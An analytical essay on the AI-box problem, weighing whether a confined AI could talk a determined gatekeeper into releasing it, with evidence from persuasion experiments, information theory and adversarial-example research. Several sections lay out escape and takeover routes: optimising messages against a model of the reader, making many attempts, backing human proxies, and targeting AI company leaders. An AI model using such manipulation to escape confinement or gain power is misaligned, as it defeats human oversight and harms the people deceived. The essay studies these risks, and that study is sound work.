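# Can an AI persuade a person through text alone? The arguments and the evidence

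## The claim in dispute and where it came from

The AI-box problem is the question of whether people could safely confine an AI more intelligent than themselves by limiting it to conversation. Even if the AI cannot break out, it can talk to someone who has the power to release it. The best-known statement of the problem is a short dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, sent to the mailing list SL4 on 6 July 2002. The dialogue, in *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), has two unnamed speakers. Yudkowsky reprinted it at the top of a web page of rules for testing the question.

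One speaker wants to keep the AI in sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to its programmers, until they are satisfied that it is safe. The second speaker replies that this might work on a machine less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, one beyond human ability, would simply convince its keepers to release it. The first speaker does not see how talking could make someone release it if they didn't want to. The second answers, "It would make you want to let it out," because a mind that thinks faster and better than a human "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". The first replies, "No matter what it says, I can always just say no." So the second speaker proposes a bet. They will spend at least two hours in a private chat channel, one playing the AI and the other playing the gatekeeper, who alone can release it. The gatekeeper gets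 ten dollars for not letting the AI out.

Further down the web page, Yudkowsky restates both positions and calls each a "very strong claim". He drops the word "probably" from his own. In the opposing claim, someone who has decided not to release the AI now says, "I can't imagine how even a real transhuman AI could persuade me".

These two claims are compatible, because one is about what a superior mind could do and the other is about what the speaker can imagine. A weak chess player who can't imagine how a grandmaster would win still loses. Yudkowsky aimed his test at this failure of imagination. When Michael Wiik, a reader of the list, called the idea ridiculous and doubted that it would prove anything, Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that people kept telling him they could not imagine being convinced against their will, and that he meant to show them wrong. By then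 he had played the AI twice and won both times. His stated aim was more modest than showing that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, would win against anybody.

The worry about confinement is older than the dialogue. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could restrain superhuman machines, by rules or physically, and still use their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to their own house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, three years of planning inside the house take about a minute and a half outside. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner, given years of their own time, could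 come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free.

Vinge's prisoner, though, can escape without changing anyone's mind about release, because the masters follow a useful suggestion and fail to see where it leads. Yudkowsky's rules excluded that route and counted only a gatekeeper's voluntary decision to let the AI go, so his claim requires a more persuasive AI than Vinge's does.

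Some readers of the list thought the scenario was badly posed. Hales (2002), in *RE: AI-Box Experiments*, objected that an AI which understood its jailer well enough to talk itself free "would never be in the bottle", because it could hardly have learned so much about people in isolation. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but pointed out that others were proposing larger boxes, or an AI that learned from the outside world before being confined. Events have since favoured Hales on this point. Language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, and few of them are kept in anything like a box. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. The question still in dispute is whether an AI can persuade a person through text alone.

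### Why a chat channel

In 2002 a private chat channel usually meant one on Internet Relay Chat, or IRC. According to *Internet Relay Chat Protocol* (Oikarinen and Reed, 1993), IRC began as a way for the users of a bulletin-board system, a computer that people dialled into to leave messages, to chat with each other, and by 1993 it ran on a worldwide network of servers. An IRC user joins a named channel, and everyone in that channel sees each line as it arrives. Whoever opens the channel can hide it and make it invitation-only, and Yudkowsky's page lists the commands for doing so.

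ICQ was the other familiar kind of typed chat, built around messages from one person to another. Israeli programmers released it in 1996, and it closed in June 2024. According to The Star's *Pioneering Internet messenger ICQ shuts after 28 years* (2024), its American owner AOL claimed more than 100 million accounts in the early 2000s, so it was not unusual for two strangers to spend an evening typing to each other.

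A text-only channel of this kind carries only typed messages, so the persuader cannot use a voice or a face, show a picture, or hand over money. If an AI can persuade through text alone, an AI with a voice and a video image is at least as persuasive, because it can still use text. If it cannot, whether it could persuade through richer channels remains an open question. Most of the evidence now also concerns text. Hackenburg and colleagues call text the natural home of large language models, and they note that political campaigns send billions of text messages in each election cycle.

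### Persuasion, manipulation and social engineering

Persuasion, in the wide sense, is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness, instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion, the harmful kind that deliberately subverts honesty and autonomy. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), by contrast, the two overlap but are not equivalent. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving reasons and treats manipulation as something quite different. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation with "rational persuasion", which uses honest argument so that people authentically endorse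 their new beliefs, and it acknowledges how hard it is to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

Some of this is only a choice of words, but manipulation is also hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) reviews attempts to do so. If manipulation is influence that escapes the target's conscious reasoning, then nagging and guilt trips don't qualify, since the victim usually notices them. Defining it as trickery covers Iago, who feeds Othello false suspicions, but excludes the friend who threatens to sulk. Defining it as pressure short of coercion includes the friend but excludes someone who only deceives. Several philosophers count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, but this doesn't explain what the two have in common. A definition that covers any non-rational influence is too broad, because it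 includes dressing up for a job interview.

People can dispute whether persuasion is fair even when it uses only true statements. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when the surgeon describes a 90 per cent survival rate rather than a 10 per cent fatality rate. Both descriptions are accurate, and the surgeon has to give one of them first. A chatbot instructed to argue for one side using facts is in a similar position, because it selects which facts the reader sees. An experiment can measure how much the reader's views changed without settling whether the chatbot persuaded fairly.

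The encyclopedia also distinguishes ordinary manipulation from global manipulation, the wholesale reprogramming of a person's mental states that philosophers imagine when they argue about free will. To "take over a human mind" sounds like the global kind. To win the bet, however, the AI player only had to persuade the gatekeeper to open a door. The gatekeeper could do that and remain the same person in every other respect, so even a clear win would not establish the claim that the game was supposed to support.

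Social engineering is a narrower term from computer security for getting into a protected system or obtaining a secret by deceiving the people who guard it. *Social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives several definitions. The narrowest covers only tricking someone into revealing information, such as a password. A broader one also includes using the victim's trust to gain unauthorised access or commit fraud. Under either definition, the victim typically does not know what is being asked. An employee who reads out a password to a fake technician, for example, thinks this is part of the job. The gatekeeper in the dialogue knows who is asking and for what, and has resolved to refuse, so successful frauds are weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's claim than they may look.

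### Three claims of different strength

Arguments about AI persuasion tend to slide between claims that need very different evidence:

1. Text can move some people to do some things.
2. An AI can do this better than the best human persuaders.
3. A superintelligence could move any determined person to do anything.

Hardly anyone denies that text can persuade some people, and weak evidence is enough to show it. If a thousand employees receive an email claiming to come from the IT department and thirty of them type in their passwords, text alone has persuaded thirty people to do something foolish, which is all an attacker needs. But the other 970 did nothing, and the thirty had not resolved to refuse. Sending the email to more people would produce more victims, but it would not show whether any text could persuade the most careful employee.

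An AI can be more persuasive than the best humans and still often fail to persuade. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. Among listeners who initially opposed the policy under discussion, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders. About half of the opponents still did not support the policy after talking with an AI, and these were study participants chatting about British policy who had not vowed beforehand to resist persuasion.

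The claim covers any determined person, so examples cannot prove it. A gatekeeper who gives in shows that one person's resolve was not enough, but leaves open how strong that resolve was. Hal Finney, another member of the list, admired the results but wondered whether the people involved had really been that committed, and what consequences they had imagined if they changed their minds. He suggested that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see how firm the commitment was. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point and promised to suggest it next time. On his web page, he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

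Failures do not settle the universal claim either. When a current model fails to persuade someone, a defender of the claim can reply that a superintelligence would have found the right words, and no superintelligence exists to test this. Since counting successes and failures can neither refute the claim nor support it, the case for it has to rest mainly on reasons to think that the right words exist for every person and that a sufficiently capable mind could find them in time.

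### How researchers measure a change of mind

Experiments on opinions usually report results in points. A participant rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talks with a persuader, and rates the statement again. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with ten stances on UK policy, in typed conversations with a median length of 14 minutes.

The raw change between the two ratings is not yet the effect. People shift a little for reasons unconnected with the argument, perhaps because they have had time to think or because they read the question differently the second time. Researchers therefore assign some participants at random to a control group, which in this experiment had a chat with ChatGPT-4o on a neutral, non-political topic, and they count only the movement beyond that group's. Take an invented case. Average agreement among the listeners rises from 40 to 52, and in the control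 group it rises from 40 to 42. Then:

effect = (52 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 12 − 2 = 10 points

Random assignment gives the two groups roughly the same starting average, so comparing only the final ratings, 52 against 42, gives the same answer. Hackenburg and colleagues use final ratings, with a statistical adjustment for where each listener began. The differences are in percentage points, not per cent. A rise from 40 to 52 is 12 points, but 30 per cent. Each estimate has a margin of error. Ordinary online workers, for instance, moved their listeners by 4.7 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.3 to 6.1, which is roughly the range of true effects that fits the data.

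Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to the change in someone who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks with the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine.

An average shift of ten points might mean that every listener moved by ten, or that one in five moved by fifty and the rest by none. The difference matters to anyone asking whether some people are immune to persuasion. Counting the listeners who change sides helps only partly, because someone who goes from 45 to 55 crosses the midpoint, while someone who goes from 5 to 45 does not, despite moving four times as far. Giving a rating also doesn't require a listener to act on it, as a gatekeeper must. Researchers can get closer to the gatekeeper's case by measuring actions instead, as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they measured how much real money people gave to charity after a conversation.

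## Arguments that text is enough

The arguments for Yudkowsky's claim start from people who were unusually persuasive and infer that an AI could be more so. Five such arguments recur, and most of them support a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's, which covers every determined person.

### People who have redirected other people's lives

Cult founders, agitators and con artists have led people to give up their savings, their families and occasionally their lives. A superintelligence would persuade at least as well as any of them, so it could lead people to do the same things. However, it is less clear how much of the human persuaders' success came from persuasion.

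*levels of superpersuasion*, a blog post from 2026, attributes much of the influence of famous persuaders to their circumstances. Grigori Rasputin gained his influence over the last Tsar and Tsarina of Russia largely because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son, and stronger-willed people ended it by murdering him. Carl Jung described Hitler as a mouthpiece for what Germans already wanted, which implies that someone else would have filled the role. Cults of personality have also depended on a poster on every street corner, which an AI in a box would not have. A commenter on the 2026 essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* pointed out that Charles Manson, who led a murderous commune in 1960s California, used drugs and power games on his followers as well as words.

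None of these men relied on text alone. Scriptures and manifestos come closer, since they have moved many readers, some to extreme acts, without being tailored to the individual. But people who read a manifesto have mostly chosen to open it, and many of its converts already know someone who believes it, so they differ from a gatekeeper who has resolved to refuse.

The premise that a superintelligence would persuade at least as well as a cult founder is not true by definition, because persuasion could be an exception to its general superiority. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated social manipulation as a separate ability in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists it as one of six "superpowers" from his account, along with intelligence amplification, strategy, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI might be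 strong in some of these and weak in others, although one that was good enough at AI research could build the social skills it lacked. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019), paraphrasing the same part of the book, adds psychological modelling, which matters for the argument about search below.

Bostrom used "superpower" only for an ability that substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. He was listing the abilities an AI might need to take over the world, and wasn't predicting that any particular AI would have them. The reading-group guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if the better comparison were an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant has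 a vastly larger brain but little control over what mice do.

### No known ceiling

An AI that only matched the best human persuaders would not establish Yudkowsky's claim, because most people have never joined a cult. The blogger nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted that anything could create cults much better than the best cult leaders in history. A "super-cult", as nostalgebraist called it, would have to attract people who are normally very disinclined to join a cult.

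Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks a quantity cannot go beyond the most extreme level observed so far. He suggested that Socrates might have theorised that the temperature could never fall below about 40 degrees Fahrenheit (4 °C), since Athens probably never got much colder. Absolute zero is about 500 Fahrenheit degrees lower, and scientists found it through careful experiments and theory. Alexander also denied that Hubbard held the human record. Hitler joined a party of fifty-five members and went on to rule Germany. Muhammad began by converting his own family and ruled Arabia by the time he died.

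The argument is that persuaders better than the best human persuader on record are probably possible, because the most extreme case on record is seldom the most extreme case possible. Many of the limits on human persuaders are limits of the human body, which strengthens the argument. Hubbard could talk to only so many people in a day, and he got tired and forgot things. An AI could begin by imitating the best persuaders and combine their strengths, so someone immune to Hubbard's style might meet one that suited them better.

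Alexander admitted that the best known manipulator might be at the limit, but he had no evidence for it. Some skills do have low ceilings. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and even a superintelligence couldn't beat that child. Physicists have a theory that explains why temperature stops where it does, but there is no comparable theory of persuasion, so neither side can calculate where the ceiling lies. Even a higher ceiling could be too low for Yudkowsky's purpose. A persuader who recruited ten times as many people as Hubbard would far exceed what nostalgebraist expected from an AI, but would still fail with most of the people alive.

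### Searching for the right message

A human speaker gets one attempt at each sentence and has to live with the result. An AI might be able to rehearse. The argument runs:

1. An AI can build a model that predicts how a particular reader will respond to a message.
2. It can try far more messages on the model than anyone could try on the reader.
3. At least one of those messages would move the reader.
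4. Therefore the AI can find such a message and send only that one.

A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* made roughly this argument and noted that it turns persuasion into an optimisation problem. The commenter also suggested a less demanding version, in which the AI sorts people into groups and learns which arguments work on each group.

Everything depends on how accurate the model is, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Suppose that messages on some topic shift a reader by 5 points on average, that their effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 2 points, and that the AI sends whichever message its model rates highest. Then:

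expected shift = 5 + r × 2 × k

Here r is the correlation between the predicted and the real effects, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for guesswork. The number k is how many standard deviations above average the best candidate typically lies, about 3.2 for a thousand candidates and 4.9 for a million. With a perfect model and a thousand candidates, the shift is 5 + 1 × 2 × 3.2, or about 11 points. With a poor model (r = 0.3), the shift is about 7 points for a thousand candidates and about 8 for a million. In this example, a more accurate model increases the shift far more than a longer search does.

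A conversation probably doesn't reveal enough for anyone to build an accurate model of one person. *levels of superpersuasion* compares the problem to two computers that display the same picture, one running Linux and the other Windows. An attack that works on one will generally fail on the other, and the screen doesn't show which is which. A reader's typed replies may reveal equally little about what produces them. The post also suggests that people don't differ much in what moves them, and that tailoring to the individual would add little to a set of about a hundred profiles. If so, the AI doesn't need a detailed model of the gatekeeper and would gain little from having one. The premise that a winning message exists at all raises the separate question of how much a channel as narrow as text can do to a reader.

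An AI can also learn from real conversations instead of simulated ones. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, worked out the cost in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). At 20 dollars an hour, 100 million dollars buys five million hours, enough for 30 million ten-minute chats, each followed by a question about what the person now thinks. But people's answers straight after a chat may not match what they believe, and may not last. An AI trained on such answers would become good at getting people to say they agree. Barnes thought that follow-up surveys and records of later behaviour could correct for some of this, though such data are harder to collect.

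### One success among many attempts

An AI can achieve its goal even if nearly all its attempts at persuasion fail. It can choose among a great many people, some of whom agree to things more readily than others, and for many purposes persuading one person is enough.

Suppose that each approach succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and that the approaches are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. Each approach then fails with probability 0.99, and 300 approaches all fail with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times:

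chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

If each person has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing, a persuader who approaches 69 people has an even chance of convincing at least one, and approaching 300 raises that to about 95 per cent. If the persuader can pick out people with a 5 per cent chance of agreeing, 59 approaches are enough for the same 95 per cent. Phone and email scammers rely on this every day.

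The calculation does not hold for a single fixed gatekeeper, because 300 messages to one person are not independent. The average of 1 per cent might mean that one person in a hundred agrees almost at once and the rest never will. The calculation would then still hold for an AI that approached 300 different people, but an AI with one gatekeeper would have a 1 per cent chance of success however many messages it sent. Real people are less sharply divided, and persistence may wear some of them down, but it can also make them suspicious.

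Targets who warn each other also limit what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose each approach has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of provoking an alarm that ends the whole campaign. The chance of succeeding before an alarm is then at most 1 in 6, or about 17 per cent, however many approaches are made. An organisation that makes it easy to report strange requests can therefore become much safer even if its staff are no harder to fool.

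### A modest advantage

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could gain power without overpowering anyone's mind. Humans such as Lenin and Hitler have taken over countries, and an AI could find ambitious people like them and help them. An AI only slightly more persuasive than the best humans could therefore end up with control of a state.

The essay grew out of a conversation with a friend who thought this argument underrates everyone else. The friend saw power as something like an efficient market, in which other people soon notice and compete away any advantage. A computer can be hacked suddenly, in the friend's view, but a society adapts to new tricks and pushes back. The essay answers that societies pushed back against Lenin too. He failed for years until a war gave him his opening, and an AI could also wait. It could back many human proxies, drop those who got nowhere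 and put more effort into the rest. The essay also rejects the idea that past dictators were merely lucky, because an open and deliberate desire for power is rare in the population but common among dictators.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because the same desire is presumably common among failed agitators, and the author concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. To know how much an AI's help would be worth, we would need to know how often well-advised agitators succeed, and we can't learn that from a list of dictators. The friend's objection also partly holds. If people discover that an AI has been backing one politician, they will look harder at the others, much like the alarm in the calculation above.

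The author thinks that the leaders of AI companies would be the first and most obvious targets. An AI that won over one of them would gain influence over software that runs almost everywhere and a chat service with close to a billion users. One commenter imagined a less dramatic case in which several talented people become attached to an AI that is likeable but not especially clever. They trust each other because they all trust the AI, and they take on work for it that none of them could have done alone.

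An AI might not need to deceive people to persuade them. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, points out that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to show them that it is in their interests, which is easiest when it's true. A market maker in shares makes money by buying from people who want to sell now and selling to people who want to buy later, and everyone involved is better off. Similarly, an AI could look for actions that benefit both itself and its listener, then present honest evidence for them. Binder regards this as a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, and expects that for a sufficiently intelligent model the bound is already well above human level. But the bound covers only cases where interests overlap. If releasing the AI would be a disaster for the gatekeeper, honest evidence favours refusing, and the AI has to use deception or pressure.

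People may also come to trust an AI because its advice is usually good. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that it will mostly be in people's interests to believe what the AI tells them, so a salesman is the wrong comparison, and that the difficulty will be noticing the occasional piece of advice that is wrong. Barnes observed that persuasion can last without convincing anyone for good in one sitting, as long as people come to prefer this adviser to others and return before the effect wears off. She compared the likely influence of such an AI to that of a charismatic and opinionated spouse.

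Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, also defines "superhuman" modestly, as meaningfully better than the best humans on several important dimensions, such as better than Bill Clinton at politics or the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. It doesn't require secret phrases that hijack a brain as malicious code hijacks a program. Linch holds that AI systems are already well within the human range, and that they can go significantly beyond the human peak and are reasonably likely to do so in the near future. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) defends the first of these claims at length. In Linch's view, superhuman persuasion would be a key ability in many of the most likely routes to an AI takeover. Even without a takeover, it could spread false beliefs or lock in preferences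 that people would have rejected after better reflection. Linch concludes that people should do far more to prevent and counteract it.

Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include lying, selective use of true facts, building movements, and changing what people expect of each other. For example, if every general believes that the other generals support a coup, each has a reason to join, and the belief becomes true without anyone's loyalties changing. An AI could be superhuman in this sense and still fail to persuade a stubborn gatekeeper in a two-hour chat. After the evaluation group METR reported on how AI is speeding up AI research, Linch judged it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion would come before fully automated AI research.

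### The argument from evolution

A counterargument is that evolution has had a very long time to improve both persuasion and resistance to it, so it should have left few easy gains for AI. Human ancestors lived among people who constantly tried to talk them into things, and those who gave way too easily or argued badly lost food, mates and allies. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* contrasted this with mathematics, for which evolution did much less to prepare people, and guessed that AI would surpass people at mathematics long before it surpassed them at persuasion.

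Barnes took the evolutionary argument seriously and listed some evidence that fits it. MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research programme on mind control, had little success, although her impression was that it wasn't especially well run. Political canvassing in the United States seems to have small effects at best, and only about 5 per cent of Americans switched their leaning from one main party to the other between 2011 and 2017. She gave a 15 per cent probability that "highly competent persuasion" would become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, but called her numbers "very made-up". She meant an AI that half of people would trust above their other sources for the next few days after talking to it for as long as they liked, despite a warning beforehand that it might lie. The AI she imagined also had a simulated face and could fake videos, so a text-only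 version would presumably be even less likely.

Evolution doesn't usually push a trait to its physical limit, though. A persuader only had to do better than the neighbours to leave more descendants, and a listener only had to resist those same neighbours. Complete resistance would also have been harmful, since people who believed nothing they heard would have ignored true warnings about predators or bad wells. The argument therefore supports a rough balance between human persuaders and human listeners, but doesn't show that the balance would hold against a non-human persuader. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that people have some defences against manipulation by other people, but that a superintelligence could plausibly discover strategies quite unlike the ones they are prepared for. AI systems have already been more persuasive than expert humans in at least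 one setting, the short text chats that Hackenburg and colleagues studied.

Barnes made a narrower version of the evolutionary argument, which holds up better. She wrote that people should not be easy to persuade "to change their actions in important ways" through short interactions with someone they don't trust. This closely fits Yudkowsky's gatekeeper, because the stakes are high, the conversation lasts an evening, and the gatekeeper has every reason to be suspicious. But the argument doesn't cover someone who has followed an AI's advice for a year and done well by it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly suggests that an AI might build up significant trust before it begins to manipulate anyone, and then only nudge a person who is already hesitating between two choices.

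## Does a narrow channel limit what can be done to the reader?

Intelligence helps a player choose the best available move, but that move may still lose. *levels of superpersuasion* (April 2026) uses this point to object to Yudkowsky's claim. A chess program far stronger than any human will lose to a mediocre player if it can use only half its pieces. Likewise, an AI that can send only 500 words would struggle to make an ordinary person do something terrible, while an AI with legs and a gun could do much more. The paper quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself.

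The author accepts that text can persuade people, and sorts persuaders into levels to ask which is the highest possible:

| Level | What a persuader at this level could do |
|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuade people of some things, but less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesman |
| 2. Ordinary human | Match a friend who really wants something, or the best salesman at the local car dealership |
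| 3. Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history, and give people goals they would not otherwise have had |
| 4a. Super-personalised or super-numerous leader | Do the same to a great many people at once, with a different approach for each |
| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible |
| 5. Arbitrary behavioural control | Make a person do anything their body is capable of |

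The author thinks AI has already reached level 1 and would be surprised if anything above 4a were possible. Persuading a determined gatekeeper to open the door, which they had resolved never to do, is roughly level 4b. Persuading any determined person to do anything is close to level 5. The author therefore expects AI persuasion to fall just short of what Yudkowsky's claim requires. Level 4a would still be dangerous, because an AI that inspired millions of people in a coordinated way could gain a great deal of power, but it would need access to those people, and that access could be restricted.

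Evidence from hypnosis is part of the reason for stopping there. Hypnotists generally can't make people harm themselves or others, they need a suggestible subject in the right setting, and some of their subjects may simply be playing along. The author compares this to the way a salesman who can sell a car to someone who wants one will find it nearly impossible to sell one to someone who doesn't, so persuading unwilling subjects may be much harder than persuading willing ones. This evidence comes only from human hypnotists, though, and the author allows that an AI with far more data might work out why people sometimes act out of character.

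### How much information a chat can carry

The simplest form of the objection is that a chat carries too little information to affect anyone much, a claim that can be tested with arithmetic. Engineers measure information in bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question between equally likely answers, and picking one of 26 equally likely letters takes 4.7 bits. Letters in English text carry much less because readers can often guess what comes next. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon described asking a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, giving the right answer after each mistake. The person guessed 89 of the 129 characters correctly. From experiments like this, Shannon estimated that a letter of ordinary literary English carries only about one bit once the reader has seen the preceding hundred or so letters.

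In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a typical conversation had six turns. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, or 55 words when the researchers held it to human length. An average English word has 4.5 letters, and a space brings that to 5.5 characters. At one bit per character:

long replies: 6 × 294 × 5.5 ≈ 9,700 bits, or roughly 10,000

short replies: 6 × 55 × 5.5 ≈ 1,800 bits, or roughly 2,000

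Ten thousand bits is little more than a kilobyte, a tiny computer file. But if a winning message exists, a chat almost certainly has room for it, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages. Seven bits are enough to identify one of a hundred personality profiles, and 33 bits are enough to identify one person out of everyone alive. Two thousand bits allow 2²⁰⁰⁰ different messages, a number with about 600 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Even Caplan's ten words hold about 55 bits, which is enough to choose among 36 quadrillion messages.

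The number of bits in a message also doesn't determine how large an effect it has. A six-digit code holds about 20 bits, whether the safe it opens is empty or contains a million pounds. Shannon's measure depends on the messages the sender could have chosen from, not on what the chosen message does to the reader. The decision to release an AI is yes or no, so the gatekeeper's answer carries at most one bit by this measure.

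Capacity does limit how much new detail a persuader can put into someone's head. Teaching a reader a million random digits takes at least about 3.3 million bits, however intelligent the teacher. Replacing a person's memories and values with a detailed new set would presumably also take more than an evening of typing, unless the person already had most of the material and the text only rearranged it. A narrow channel is therefore a serious obstacle to changing a person this extensively, though it hardly limits attempts to get them to do one simple thing, such as open a door.

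### How fast a reader can take it in

A faster connection would not help the AI much, because the reader is slower than the connection. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most between 175 and 300. Claims of reading more than 1,000 words per minute are not credible, because readers at that speed understand much less of the text.

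At the average reading speed, a person needs about 74 seconds to read a 294-word reply that the AI produced in less than a second. Six such replies take a little over seven minutes to read, about half of a typical 14-minute conversation in these experiments. A gatekeeper who spent an entire two-hour game reading could read about 28,600 words, or about 157,000 bits.

People may use information even more slowly than they read it. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews measurements from most of a century and concludes that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather about a billion. An advanced typist, for example, types 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second, which is 10 bits per second at Shannon's estimate of one bit per character. In blindfolded Rubik's cube solving, where competitors inspect the cube first, one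 record holder took in the 65 bits that specify a scrambled cube in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. The review puts reading somewhat higher, at 28 to 45 bits per second, though Brysbaert's average reading speed and Shannon's estimate together give only about 22.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure of 10 bits measures how much uncertainty a person can remove each second about the outcome of a task. A typist's choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard they press the key doesn't. Even this rate allows for 8,400 bits in a 14-minute conversation and 72,000 in a two-hour game, so the reader's slowness doesn't support the simple objection that a narrow channel limits what can be done to them.

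The estimate also makes the difference between text and video look smaller. According to The New York Times (2024), streaming high-definition video takes about 5 million bits per second. Zheng and Meister think a viewer never extracts more than about 10 of those bits each second, and they estimate about 13 bits per second for listening to speech. If so, video transmits far more data than text but doesn't inform a person much faster.

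A critic interviewed by The New York Times accepted the estimate for conscious tasks but pointed out that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk. A warm tone of voice might similarly make a listener more trusting without the listener noticing, and tests of typing or cube-solving would not detect that effect. So even if the estimate is right for conscious tasks, a voice or a face might still persuade people more than text alone.

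### Whether a winning message exists

A chat has room for a persuasive message, but there may be no message that would make a particular gatekeeper open the door. The best-known reason to suspect that one might exist comes from adversarial inputs, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that an artificial neural network gets them badly wrong. To make one from a photograph of an elephant, the attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's answer, then adjusts the pixels step by step until the network classifies the image as a clock with high confidence, although a person still sees an elephant.

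If brains have similar weaknesses, some odd sequence of words might trigger a specific action. *Levels of superpersuasion* counts this as part of the case for level 5, along with experiments in which researchers set off or suppressed seizures in rats by shining light on particular neurons. But those researchers had to insert proteins into the neurons and expose the brain, which is very different from sending it text. A seizure is also a much cruder result than making an animal walk over and pick something up.

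Adversarial images, which are built to fool computer models, have also influenced people's judgments. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that such images affected what people said they saw after a brief look. The images were built using models adapted to imitate the first stages of human vision. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two nearly identical versions of one picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even when the picture showed something else. People chose the version altered towards "cat" a few percentage points more often than chance. The alterations in these untimed experiments changed each pixel by at most 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

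Shifting people's forced choices between near-identical pictures by a few points is very far from controlling them. The same kind of alteration can completely change a network's answer, while people go on seeing the original object. Researchers also disagree about how much human and network vision have in common. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* tested several types of adversarial image and found that people agreed with the networks at close to chance level after controlling for details such as which answers people could choose from. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) proposes a "crocodile conjecture" that no tiny alteration to a picture of bananas will make a person see a crocodile. The paper concedes that nobody strictly knows, but considers a true adversarial example for humans exceedingly unlikely.

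Text is in some ways a worse medium than images for such attacks. An attacker can change a pixel by an amount too small to notice, but a reader sees every word, and a string of nonsense that could trigger an action would look suspicious before it worked. The nearest equivalent in language is perhaps a surgeon's choice between quoting a survival rate and a fatality rate, and even that only influences a decision the patient has not yet made.

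*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) offers a better comparison. In the experiment, people chose repeatedly between two squares on a screen. After each choice they saw either a smiley face, which meant a reward, or a sad face. To make people prefer one of the squares, an AI adversary secretly decided in advance which squares would give a reward on each trial. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply reward the target square every time.

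The researchers first trained a neural network to predict people's choices, using data from 484 earlier participants. They then trained the adversary against this network instead of against people. With 157 new participants, the adversary got people to choose its target square 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent one might expect when both squares have the same number of rewards. In simulations, it tended to put rewards on the target square when the person was about to choose that square. It used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square and see them.

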